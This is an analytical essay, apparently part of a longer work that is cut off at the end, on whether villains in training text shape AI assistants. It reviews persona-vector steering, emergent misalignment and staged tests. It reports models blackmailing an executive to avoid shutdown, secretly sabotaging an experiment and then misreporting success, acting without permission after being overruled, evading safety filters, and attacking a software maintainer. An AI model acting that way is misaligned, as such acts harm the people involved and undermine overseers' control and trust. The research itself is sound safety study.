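A model that can write a convincing murderer might use that ability only when a text calls for a murderer, as a crime novelist does. Or some of the murderer's traits could carry over to the assistant that developers build from the model. Researchers have studied this by examining models' internal activity and by giving finished assistants small amounts of extra training.

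### What the persona selection model predicts

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, each post-training example is evidence about which characters from pretraining the Assistant resembles. If a developer rewards answers that a villain would be more likely to give than an honest helper would, the Assistant should become more villainous, even if the examples never mention a villain.

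Text can also influence the Assistant by describing it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

By this reasoning, evil computers in fiction, such as HAL 9000, should matter more than evil humans, because the Assistant is an AI too. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was "making paperclips", a standard example in stories about AI takeover. The paperclips probably came from those stories, but the answer doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers had supplied that idea.

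### Extracting an "evil" vector

If the theory is right, a base model should represent villainous traits before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such traits in OLMo-3-7B, a small version of Olmo 3 whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. They adapted a method from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* and defined "evil" as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people out of malice. For each saved copy, they extracted a vector as follows:

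1. They wrote five pairs of descriptions of a man called Alex, cruel in one version and kind in the other. They combined these with 20 unfinished sentences, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".
2. The base model continued each text. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence, and the researchers kept only coherent ones that matched the description.
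3. They recorded the model's average internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, while it wrote the cruel continuations (*h*⁺) and the kind ones (*h*⁻).
4. They subtracted one average from the other to get the persona vector: *v* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻.

To test a vector, they added it to the model's activity while the model wrote something new, which researchers call steering:

new activity = old activity + *c* × *μ* × *v* / ‖*v*‖

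Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of the vector, *μ* is the typical size of the model's activity, and *c* sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for cruel continuations and (1, 2) for kind ones. The vector would be (4, 0). With *μ* at 10 and *c* at 0.5, steering would add 5 to the first number and leave the second unchanged.

The researchers steered the base model toward evil with a *c* of 0.5, which is a strong push. One test sentence began "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business". Without steering, an early copy of the model completed the sentence by describing how he would produce things nobody else could. With steering, it generated "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

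### Evil comes early

Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working evil vector within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion of some 6 trillion tokens. They estimated that its effect levelled off at about 12 billion tokens, so it was near full strength almost as soon as they could extract it. They could not look much earlier because the model did not yet write coherently. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

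The vector kept changing after that. The earliest persona vectors scored only about 0.3 against the final ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The model's portrayal of evil also changed, with harm done for pleasure becoming more common in the cruel continuations early in training.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil appears early because it is "shallow and ubiquitous online", whereas humour, which had barely emerged by the end of pretraining, takes more skill. They did not test this and left the question of which text produces personas to future work. Evil's early appearance may have little to do with the number of villains in a corpus. A model that has learned which words go with "cause harm" may already be able to continue a description of a cruel man. It could learn those words from crime reports or video-game guides as easily as from novels.

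Steering with vectors from early in pretraining also made the finished assistant more evil, so post-training had not erased what they represent. During post-training, steering towards evil worked better after the assistant learned to imitate sample answers, perhaps because such models are easier to steer. The effect fell in the next stage, preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A last stage of training on problems with checkable answers reduced it only slightly further.

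The researchers got a less clear result when they repeated the work on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. Evil vectors taken from the earliest available copy onward worked on the base model. But those taken before about 13 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens barely affected the finished assistant, so the early representation of evil does not carry over equally well in every model.

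### Descriptions, dialogue and stories

Villains appear in several forms in a corpus, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil vectors from dialogue and short stories, and tried each vector on all three kinds of text. The first row of the table gives the average evil score out of 100 without steering, and the other rows give the points that steering added.

| Source of the vector | Effect on descriptions | Effect on dialogue | Effect on stories |
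|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (average score) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three combined | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

All the effects were statistically significant except the dialogue vector's effect on stories. The vector from stories had its largest effect on dialogue, so what a model represents when it writes a fictional villain can also change how a character talks in an ordinary conversation. This matters for assistants, which mostly produce dialogue. But the three vectors point in rather different directions, with similarities below 0.5, so the model doesn't seem to have a single representation of evil.

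The first row may matter most for the argument about fiction, because the base model could produce an evil character but rarely did so without steering. The average score without steering was below 2 in all three kinds of text. A second judge model gave 2.2 for descriptions and 1.5 for the other two. The openings named no genre, and several gave Alex a chance to misbehave, such as when Alex finds a security flaw in a major system.

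The results are consistent with an occasional villain. The standard deviation for unsteered descriptions was 8.7, which is large for an average of 1.5. Both figures would be about that size if 3 continuations in 100 scored 50 and the rest scored 0. We can't tell whether 3 in 100 would be too many without a count of how often real people in such situations behave maliciously.

The test would also miss much of what people fear from an assistant. Each continuation stopped after 64 tokens, or about 50 words, which leaves little room for a plot to develop. The score measured malice, so a betrayal out of ambition, like David's, would probably barely raise it.

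### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Steering involves interfering with a model's internal activity, but training can bring out similar behaviour without that interference. Jan Betley and colleagues found that after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI with other kinds of bad answers. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o produce 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. Training on either kind of wrong answer, but not on the correct ones, made the model broadly misaligned. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained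 on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. They picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had increased most on a set of test questions, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better.

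This fits the persona selection model well. Someone who gives dangerous advice about brakes is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence that the Assistant is malicious. Wang and colleagues tested part of this mechanism by artificially raising the toxic persona feature in the original model. The model then predicted the wrong answers more accurately and nearly all the sets of correct answers less accurately, so raising the feature is an easy way for training to reduce the model's errors in predicting bad advice.

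The effect of training on an answer also depends on its context. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same insecure code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned if the user's message asks for insecure code. In their short summary of the theory, they compare this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. By the same logic, post-training that includes writing a villain on request shouldn't make the Assistant villainous.

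Further training on about 120 examples of secure code also returned the misaligned GPT-4o almost to normal, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. These experiments started with a well-behaved assistant, and it took thousands of bad answers to bring out villainous behavior. Mixing in good answers could prevent it. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code, three quarters of the examples had to be flawed.

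### What activates the "toxic persona"?

Wang and colleagues also looked for ordinary text that activates the feature, and they describe the passages that activate it most strongly as "quotes from morally questionable characters". This sounds like evidence that the feature came from fictional villains, and Marks and colleagues quote the phrase to support their theory.

The three web passages that Wang and colleagues print don't support that reading, since none comes from a novel or a film. The first quotes captured German airmen from the Second World War joking about shooting at mansions. They are morally questionable, but they are real people. The second is a mock history of Texas, which says that the state patriotically reintroduced slavery by using prisoners of war. Its offensive voice belongs to the satirist. The third is a news report on the Ernies, Australian awards for the year's most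 sexist remarks.

Three passages are a small sample. They came from WebText, GPT-2's training collection, which contains a lot of journalism and probably few novels, so a search of it could hardly have found many passages from thrillers. The feature may respond just as strongly to a fictional villain such as Iago. The printed examples show only that a model could have learned the feature from history, satire and news.

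Three of the other nine features have "fiction" in their labels, and one, "conflict in fiction", responds to fan fiction. Steering GPT-4o with that feature increased misalignment, which is the closest link in this work between fictional conflict and an assistant's bad behaviour. But the feature was not among the 1,000 that rose most on the bad-advice examples, whereas the toxic persona feature ranked 58th.

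The labels may also be imprecise. The passages printed for "sarcasm in fiction" include a personal anecdote about disability, a writer's account of joking and then sharing vodka with a man called Kolya, and a sarcastic email exchange about unpaid design work.

### Training on the villains' stories

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made four open models misaligned by training them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of test questions. Like Wang and colleagues, they then found internal features that caused such answers. Steering Google's Gemma 3 27B with a single feature raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%.

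They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. This time they found many narratives about villainous characters and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, which suggests that reading about villains isn't enough to turn an assistant into one. But training did make the models misaligned when a language model had first turned the same content into questions and answers.

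This experiment is the most direct evidence that a model can learn from a villain's story without taking on the villain's character. It also agrees with the persona selection model, in which a story is evidence about the person in it, while an answer in a chat is evidence about the Assistant. An important limit is that Vetter and colleagues gave the documents to finished assistants, whose character was already settled. The same documents might have more influence in pretraining, when the model is still learning what an assistant is like.

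Turning the documents into questions and answers changed both their format and their wording, which now came from a model. Vetter and colleagues could not tell which change mattered. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the format isn't enough. They trained GPT-4o on human-written material that included poor answers to maths questions, and found almost no misalignment once they excluded models that had become incoherent. But people usually get maths wrong by accident, so those answers are weak evidence of the writer's character. Malicious answers written by people would be a better test.

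Emergent misalignment may involve more than a change of character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play characters. They asked models to answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 people, ten times each. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before it was trained on insecure code and 73% of the time afterwards. Its answers as the same character also became less consistent.

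Training on secure code also raised the share of extreme ratings, but by less, to 48%, so part of the damage comes from any extra training. The models did not do measurably worse on a test of general knowledge. Costa and Vicente think both processes may happen together. If so, a misaligned model is less like a well-drawn villain than the persona selection model implies, and some of its behaviour comes from a cruder sense of character in general.

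### The Waluigi effect

An older argument holds that stories prime a model for a villain even when developers train it only on good behaviour. In Nintendo's video games, Waluigi is the nasty counterpart of the hero Luigi. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, claimed that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. Nardo gave three reasons, followed by a conjecture about long conversations:

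- Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. If a novel opens with a character vowing never to eat croissants, readers expect croissants.
- It takes a lot of information to specify a character, but very little to reverse one. Once a model represents a polite and honest assistant, a rude and dishonest one is only a few changes away.
- Stories pair a protagonist with an antagonist who has the opposite traits, as *101 Dalmatians* pairs a couple who love dogs with Cruella de Vil.
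- A secret villain can behave well for as long as necessary, but a good character never behaves badly. One bad line therefore rules out the good character for the rest of the conversation, while no good line rules out the villain. In the end, Nardo conjectured, the model will settle on the villain.

None of these studies tested whether rules lead a model to expect rule-breaking. It would be fairly easy to test this by comparing how often a base model writes that Alex does harm when the prompt describes his strong principles and when it gives no description of him. LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* page also attributes the effect to the "Evil All Along" plot, in which a trusted character turns out to be the villain. That plot would matter outside fiction only if the model treated an ordinary conversation as a story.

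The claim about reversal has better support. Moskvoretskii and colleagues got their vector by subtracting the model's representation of a kind Alex from its representation of a cruel one. Adjusting a single feature was enough to make GPT-4o nasty or to improve a misaligned model. These results show only that a small change can switch a model to the opposite character, not that training the good character made the switch easier.

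The evidence on that point is mixed. Steering OLMo-3-7B towards evil became easier after the model learned from sample answers, as Nardo would predict, but harder after preference training. The evil vector also existed long before anyone trained the model to be helpful. This fits an objection in *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* that training for a simple good trait shouldn't make its opposite easier to bring out if the corpus already contains both.

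The point about antagonists seems mistaken. Cruella de Vil is a different person from the dog lovers, and her arrival doesn't make them cruel. In a conversation between an assistant and a user, a model that predicted an antagonist might equally predict that it would be the user. Carroll and colleagues also surveyed readers of Victorian novels, who rated protagonists as more agreeable than average. That is some reason to expect that a model that cast the assistant as the protagonist would keep it kind.

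The conjecture about long conversations is partly right. A bad line makes further bad lines more likely, just as one betrayal made the story about Helen's business partner more likely to be a thriller. But that doesn't mean the villain will eventually appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 1% chance that its polite character is secretly a villain, and that a villain would reveal himself in 5% of replies. Over 50 replies, a villain would have a 92% chance of revealing himself at least once. If all 50 replies are polite, the chance that the character is a villain therefore falls from 1% to less than 0.1%.

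If the model predicts perfectly and the user doesn't steer it, the chance that a villain ever appears can't exceed the original 1%, however long the conversation lasts. The probability of a villain who never slips up stays at 1%, but he does no harm until something changes, such as getting a chance to act unobserved. Nardo is right that rewarding good answers wouldn't remove this kind of villain, the Iago of the persona selection model, but it wouldn't make him more likely either.

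Nardo's main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which in early 2023 turned rude in some conversations and, according to Nardo, never turned polite again. The conversations came from a list of examples of its bad behaviour. A conversation in which the chatbot was briefly rude and then apologised would have been less likely to make the list.

### A mostly decent inheritance?

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* gives a more hopeful account of pretraining. Human writing is full of judgements about conduct. A promise binds the person who makes it, and someone who makes an excuse admits there was a standard to meet. To predict such text well, a model has to learn what people regard as fair or harmful. The essay calls the result a "normative prior" and argues that post-training works by selecting from it.

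On this view, villains are less of a threat because a corpus usually makes clear that they are villains. The essay includes two caveats: an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well isn't a saint, and models learn not only good behaviour but also to cut corners and conceal their mistakes, as people do under pressure.

The low evil scores of unsteered base models fit this account but don't establish it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured malice, not kindness, and the unsteered continuations they print are mostly bland. In one, Alex's manager asks whether a useless new process is an improvement. Alex's answer, that he doesn't know and supposes it's a good thing, is neither villainous nor particularly honest.

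The essay also lists findings that would count against it, such as base models being no more inclined towards human behaviour under some prompts than under others. This is a weak test, because the behaviour of a model that had learned saints and villains equally well would also vary with the prompt.

In a more informative comparison from March 2026, which the essay cites, researchers used base models and their post-trained versions to predict thousands of decisions that people had made in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where players could reward or punish each other's earlier moves, the base models were the better predictors by nearly 10 to 1. In games with a single round, the post-trained versions did better. A base model that expected everyone to scheme like Iago, or everyone to be kind, would have predicted the longer games badly.

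## When does an AI assistant fall back on a dramatic script?

The base models that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested seldom wrote malicious continuations, but each prompt was a single unfinished sentence with hardly any plot. In 2025 Anthropic gave finished assistants a scenario much more like the middle of a thriller, and most of them resorted to blackmail.

### A secret, a threat and a deadline

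Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes a test in which the assistant plays Alex, an AI that handles email at an invented company and has instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that has different goals. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair. In an early demonstration, the evidence of the affair was an email from a woman who had found his blue tie under her bed.

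The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed to be the only option that would work. Colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and the people next in line for Kyle's job agreed with him. The researchers ran this version 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Twelve of the 16 models did it more than half the time. But GPT-4o did it in 15% of runs, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did.

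When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, even though the secret was still available. When they kept the threat but gave the replacement the same goals, Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 stopped completely. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

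Anthropic acknowledges that the test may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect. Chekhov advised playwrights that if a gun hangs on the wall in the first act, somebody should fire it later. The prompt put the affair and the shutdown close together, so a model that had learned how plots work might have predicted that one would affect the other.

### Three possible causes

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

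1. The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Other training, which was supposed to make Claude more capable, had harmed its conduct as a side effect.
3. Safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation is largely right. The safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. That was enough for a chatbot, but in the blackmail test the model could send emails on its own. They say Claude treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it according to expectations from pretraining about how an AI would behave. This explanation applies the persona selection model to a situation that post-training had not covered.

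Some of the best evidence against the first two explanations comes from the model the researchers started with. They had given a base model only a short course of general chat training, with no reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training in which a model's answers earn rewards or penalties. It already committed blackmail more than 60% of the time. It had never received a reward for anything, so misplaced rewards can't have been necessary. But the chat examples came from Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs, so they could have passed on some habits from there.

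Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that the rate of misconduct fell only slightly during a scaled-down version of the company's usual safety training, and levelled off early. If the training had been encouraging blackmail, the rate should have risen.

The case against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues argue that misconduct fell during reinforcement learning. But the experiment used only tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it could not show the effect of months of reinforcement learning on coding problems.

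### An AI by another name

If the model falls back on a general idea of how AIs behave, it should behave worse when playing some other AI than when playing Claude. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with a different scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. They changed only the AI's name, choosing the alternatives at random. The model sabotaged the research much more often under the other names, although it still did so quite often when the AI was called Claude.

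This is good evidence that some of what the model learned in post-training was tied to a particular character. We can infer less from it about where the other characters' behaviour came from, which could have been science fiction or any other text about agents under pressure.

The researchers found another sign of the same separation. Models they had trained on documents about Claude's values answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

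### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the model's expectations directly by training on new fiction. They showed a base model Anthropic's constitution, a long description of how Claude should think and behave, and had the model write stories about a superintelligent AI that lived up to that description. They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by general chat training, and compared it with a model that had only the chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the tests, though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

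Fourteen million tokens is about as much text as 100 novels, far less than the fiction in a corpus like Olmo 3's. But these tokens came after all the other training text, and they were all about how an AI should behave. A hundred novels scattered through pretraining might have had much less effect.

Larger collections worked better. One contained more than 300 million tokens, mostly blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, with some stories. It reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Another large collection, with more emphasis on stories, reduced the rate from 65% to 19%.

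In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to their other documents. Misconduct fell further, to between a third and three quarters of its level with the documents alone. Many of the stories were about undramatic events, such as a difficult conversation with a user. They described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and showed it setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm. The researchers wanted it to behave like a psychologically healthy person.

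The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had already been trained on documents about the constitution. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout. This suggests that later training doesn't just overwrite what a model has learned from documents, because the four versions should then have converged.

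### Was science fiction to blame?

When Anthropic announced the work on social media, it said the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Finn (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, writing that when Claude falls back on its training data, it acts like the AIs in stories such as *The Terminator*, *2001* and *The Matrix*.

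The experiments don't establish that science fiction in the pretraining data caused the blackmail, because nobody removed the science fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped. The researchers instead added examples of good behaviour, which can reduce bad behaviour whatever its cause.

Simon Lermen's essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026) makes this objection in detail. "Hyperstition" here means that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. Lermen accepts that pretraining affects behavior, but describes two other theories that fit the same results. The model could have learned from the many stories in which one human blackmails another, and acted like a disgruntled employee. Or reinforcement learning could have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the original cause.

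The theory about human blackmailers matters most for the argument about fiction and news. If it is right, the relevant text includes thrillers, crime reports and office dramas with no AI in them, and removing every story about killer robots from a corpus would do little good. Stories like *Othello* may hardly matter if Anthropic is right instead. The experiments don't show which view is correct, because every added story was about an AI.

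A reader replied to Lermen that the cause of a problem and its best remedy can differ. The stories show that what a model learns from documents still affects its behavior after standard post-training, which makes pretraining a more plausible source of the problem. That is a fair point, but it supports pretraining in general as the source, not text about evil AIs in particular.

Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which feature of the stories mattered. They believe the attention to psychological health helped, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough. The stories also illustrated the constitution, so they may have worked partly by teaching its contents.

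In the comparison with 14 million tokens, the control model was trained on no extra documents, so the result doesn't separate the effect of good AIs from the effect of more fiction. It would help to compare the stories about good AIs with stories of the same length about kind people, or about neither kindness nor AI. If stories about kind people worked nearly as well, the model would be learning from human characters too.

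### Advice for people in trouble

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to fill the gap in safety training with conversations. They began with scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by acting unethically. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which it declined to do so had little effect. Answers that also explained the ethical reasons for declining worked far better.

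In the next attempt, which was less like the tests, the user has an ethical dilemma and the AI only has to give advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power company wants to let automated defences act without waiting for human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible.

The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

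| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |

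The last row refers to a step in which Claude compared each answer with the constitution and rewrote it. Without this step, the advice was almost useless. The quality of the answers therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, and the conversations didn't work merely because they were about ethics.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the fall from 65% to 19%, because the advice was used to train a finished assistant, the stories were used to train a base model, and the tests differed. Still, training on 3 million tokens of conversation nearly eliminated the misconduct without changing anything the model had read about fictional AIs. A gap in safety training would explain this at least as well as a bad corpus would.

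The two ideas are compatible, since a gap would explain why the model fell back on pretraining and the corpus would explain the behavior that resulted. But they suggest different priorities. If a few thousand good conversations can close the gap, a developer has less reason to worry about the thrillers in the corpus, at least in situations those conversations prepare the model for.

In another experiment, researchers took ordinary safety exercises, in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, and made the background instructions more varied. Models trained on a mixture that included these exercises improved faster in the blackmail and sabotage tests. The exercises contained no new moral lesson, so part of the original problem may have been that the model had learned to behave well only in plain chats.

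### How newer models score

According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time. This change is hard to interpret for two reasons.

Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Anthropic stopped training models on them because this could hide a problem without solving it.

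The models may also recognise the test. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the report that accompanied the model, covers a broader set of scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations. The model behaved almost perfectly but often wrote that it was probably being tested, and Anthropic decided not to treat the result as evidence of safety. Models pretrained after Anthropic published the blackmail test could also have been trained on descriptions of it. Pretraining for the models in the story experiments ended before then.

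Newer models still misbehave in other scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. The project leader overrules it, restricts its right to post messages and schedules the experiment for ten that night. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that everything had gone well.

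None of the five Claude models in this scenario secretly sabotaged the experiment, but all of them sometimes interfered without permission and told the team. This happened in as few as 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 and as many as 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on only some of the models.

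Other recent problems look less like a dramatic script. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of two later Claude models, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters to finish a task. In its own report on those models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. An assistant could evade a filter without following a villain's script, simply because it has learned that finishing the task matters most.

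### Do staged scenarios invite staged behaviour?

Critics argue that tests like the blackmail scenario reveal more about the people who write them than about the models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares these tests to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. One chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to produce language until a researcher studied the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

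Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish between what a model can do and what it tends to do. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't predict how the actor behaves at home. Similarly, the blackmail test shows that a model can produce blackmail when the prompt leads towards it, but not how often it would do so in a less contrived situation.

They also suggest that much of the alarm comes from the story surrounding the conflict. Nobody worries when a model told to recommend one dessert wavers after learning that another is better. But when a model wavers between finishing its work and obeying an order to shut down, people may see a machine fighting for survival, even though it has the same difficulty with conflicting instructions.

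People can add more drama when they retell what a model did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a human to solve a visual puzzle for it and had lied about being a robot. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls this account "wildly misleading". Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and used it for the model.

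In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers behind the blackmail test, as saying that they went through hundreds of prompts and had to make the scenarios increasingly detailed to get their result. Lynch was surprised that prompts designed for Claude also worked on other companies' models without changes.

Thezvi takes this as a sign that the behaviour is not a quirk of one model. That is probably right, but it doesn't answer the objection that the scenario was staged. Companies train their models on much of the same web text, so if one model responds to a plot as a thriller, the others should too.

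Anthropic tested more directly whether the model misbehaves because it recognizes the scenario as a test. It told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. The model committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of the runs it classified as tests. If recognizing a test had caused the misbehavior, the rate should have been higher in the runs it classified as tests.

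This reply is weaker than it looks, because recognising a safety test is different from following a story. A model that recognises a test may be able to give the answer the examiners want. A model can also follow a dramatic plot without classifying it as a test, and the instruction offered only two choices, neither of which was fiction. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

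Asking the model whether its situation was real or a test seems to have changed its behaviour. Claude Opus 4 said the situation was real in 21.4% of the 500 runs and a test in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. Runs in the first two groups that ended in blackmail made up about 16% of all runs. Even if the model had also committed blackmail in every run without a verdict, the overall rate would be only about 30%, far below its rates in the original experiments. Considering what kind of situation it is in may be enough to stop a model from following a script.

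Another way to answer the critics is to make the scenario less dramatic. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had attacked the test as unserious, rewrote it to resemble ordinary business use. According to thezvi, nostalgebraist was surprised that Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself. The result seemed to depend heavily on one line of the prompt, about the model's ability to go on pursuing its goals, so a hint about goals may matter as much as the plot. However, Lynch says that blackmail in the original test persists without that line.

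As with the simulated nuclear crises, a fuller test would present the same situation in a dramatic version and a dull one. The dramatic version could make the affair the subject of a tense late-night exchange, while the dull one could reduce it to a detail in a hotel bill among hundreds of routine messages. The original control condition could not isolate the effect of the drama because it also removed the model's reasons for blackmail.

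### Real work can look dramatic too

Defenders of the tests also argue that an assistant should behave well even when a situation resembles fiction. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* makes this case by describing language models as text simulators. If they are, an artificial scenario can show which character a model will simulate when a prompt calls for one.

Real tasks sometimes resemble the setup of a dramatic story. Lynch and colleagues describe an incident in which an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Rejection followed by revenge is a familiar plot, but we can't tell from one incident how common such behaviour is, or whether the agent learned it from stories.

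Office email also contains affairs, dismissals and deadlines, though seldom all together. If one inbox in a million contained a secret, a threat and a deadline on a given day (an invented rate), assistants reading 10 million inboxes would face something like the blackmail test ten times a day. An assistant that behaves badly only in dramatic situations could therefore still harm real people, and it would be less likely than Claude Opus 4 was to suspect that the situation was made up.

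## Why do finished assistants write mild stories and weak villains?

Someone who asks an assistant for a story, without specifying more, usually gets a gentle one. If assistants treated every situation as the start of a thriller, their fiction should be full of schemers. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* examines stories that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote for 236 countries, 50 for each, from prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In a typical American one, a woman comes home from a stressful job in the city, hears that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings, and organises a community event that revives the town. The developer is the closest the plot has to a villain. The Norwegian stories have a similar plot, but the heroine meets forest spirits first.

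### Happier plots than people write

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, found a similar mildness in GPT-4. They collected Wikipedia's plot summaries of 819 recent films and had GPT-4 write its own from each film's genre, opening situation and reworded title. People with training in English or story analysis then labelled 440 of the summaries. The hero's fortunes fell steadily in 14.6% of the human plots but only 1.3% of GPT-4's. They rose steadily in 4.4% of the human plots and 13.0% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax too early, which left less room for suspense.

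Newer models write strikingly similar stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories using prompts no more specific than "Write a story". The stories came from four small models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Just over half contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

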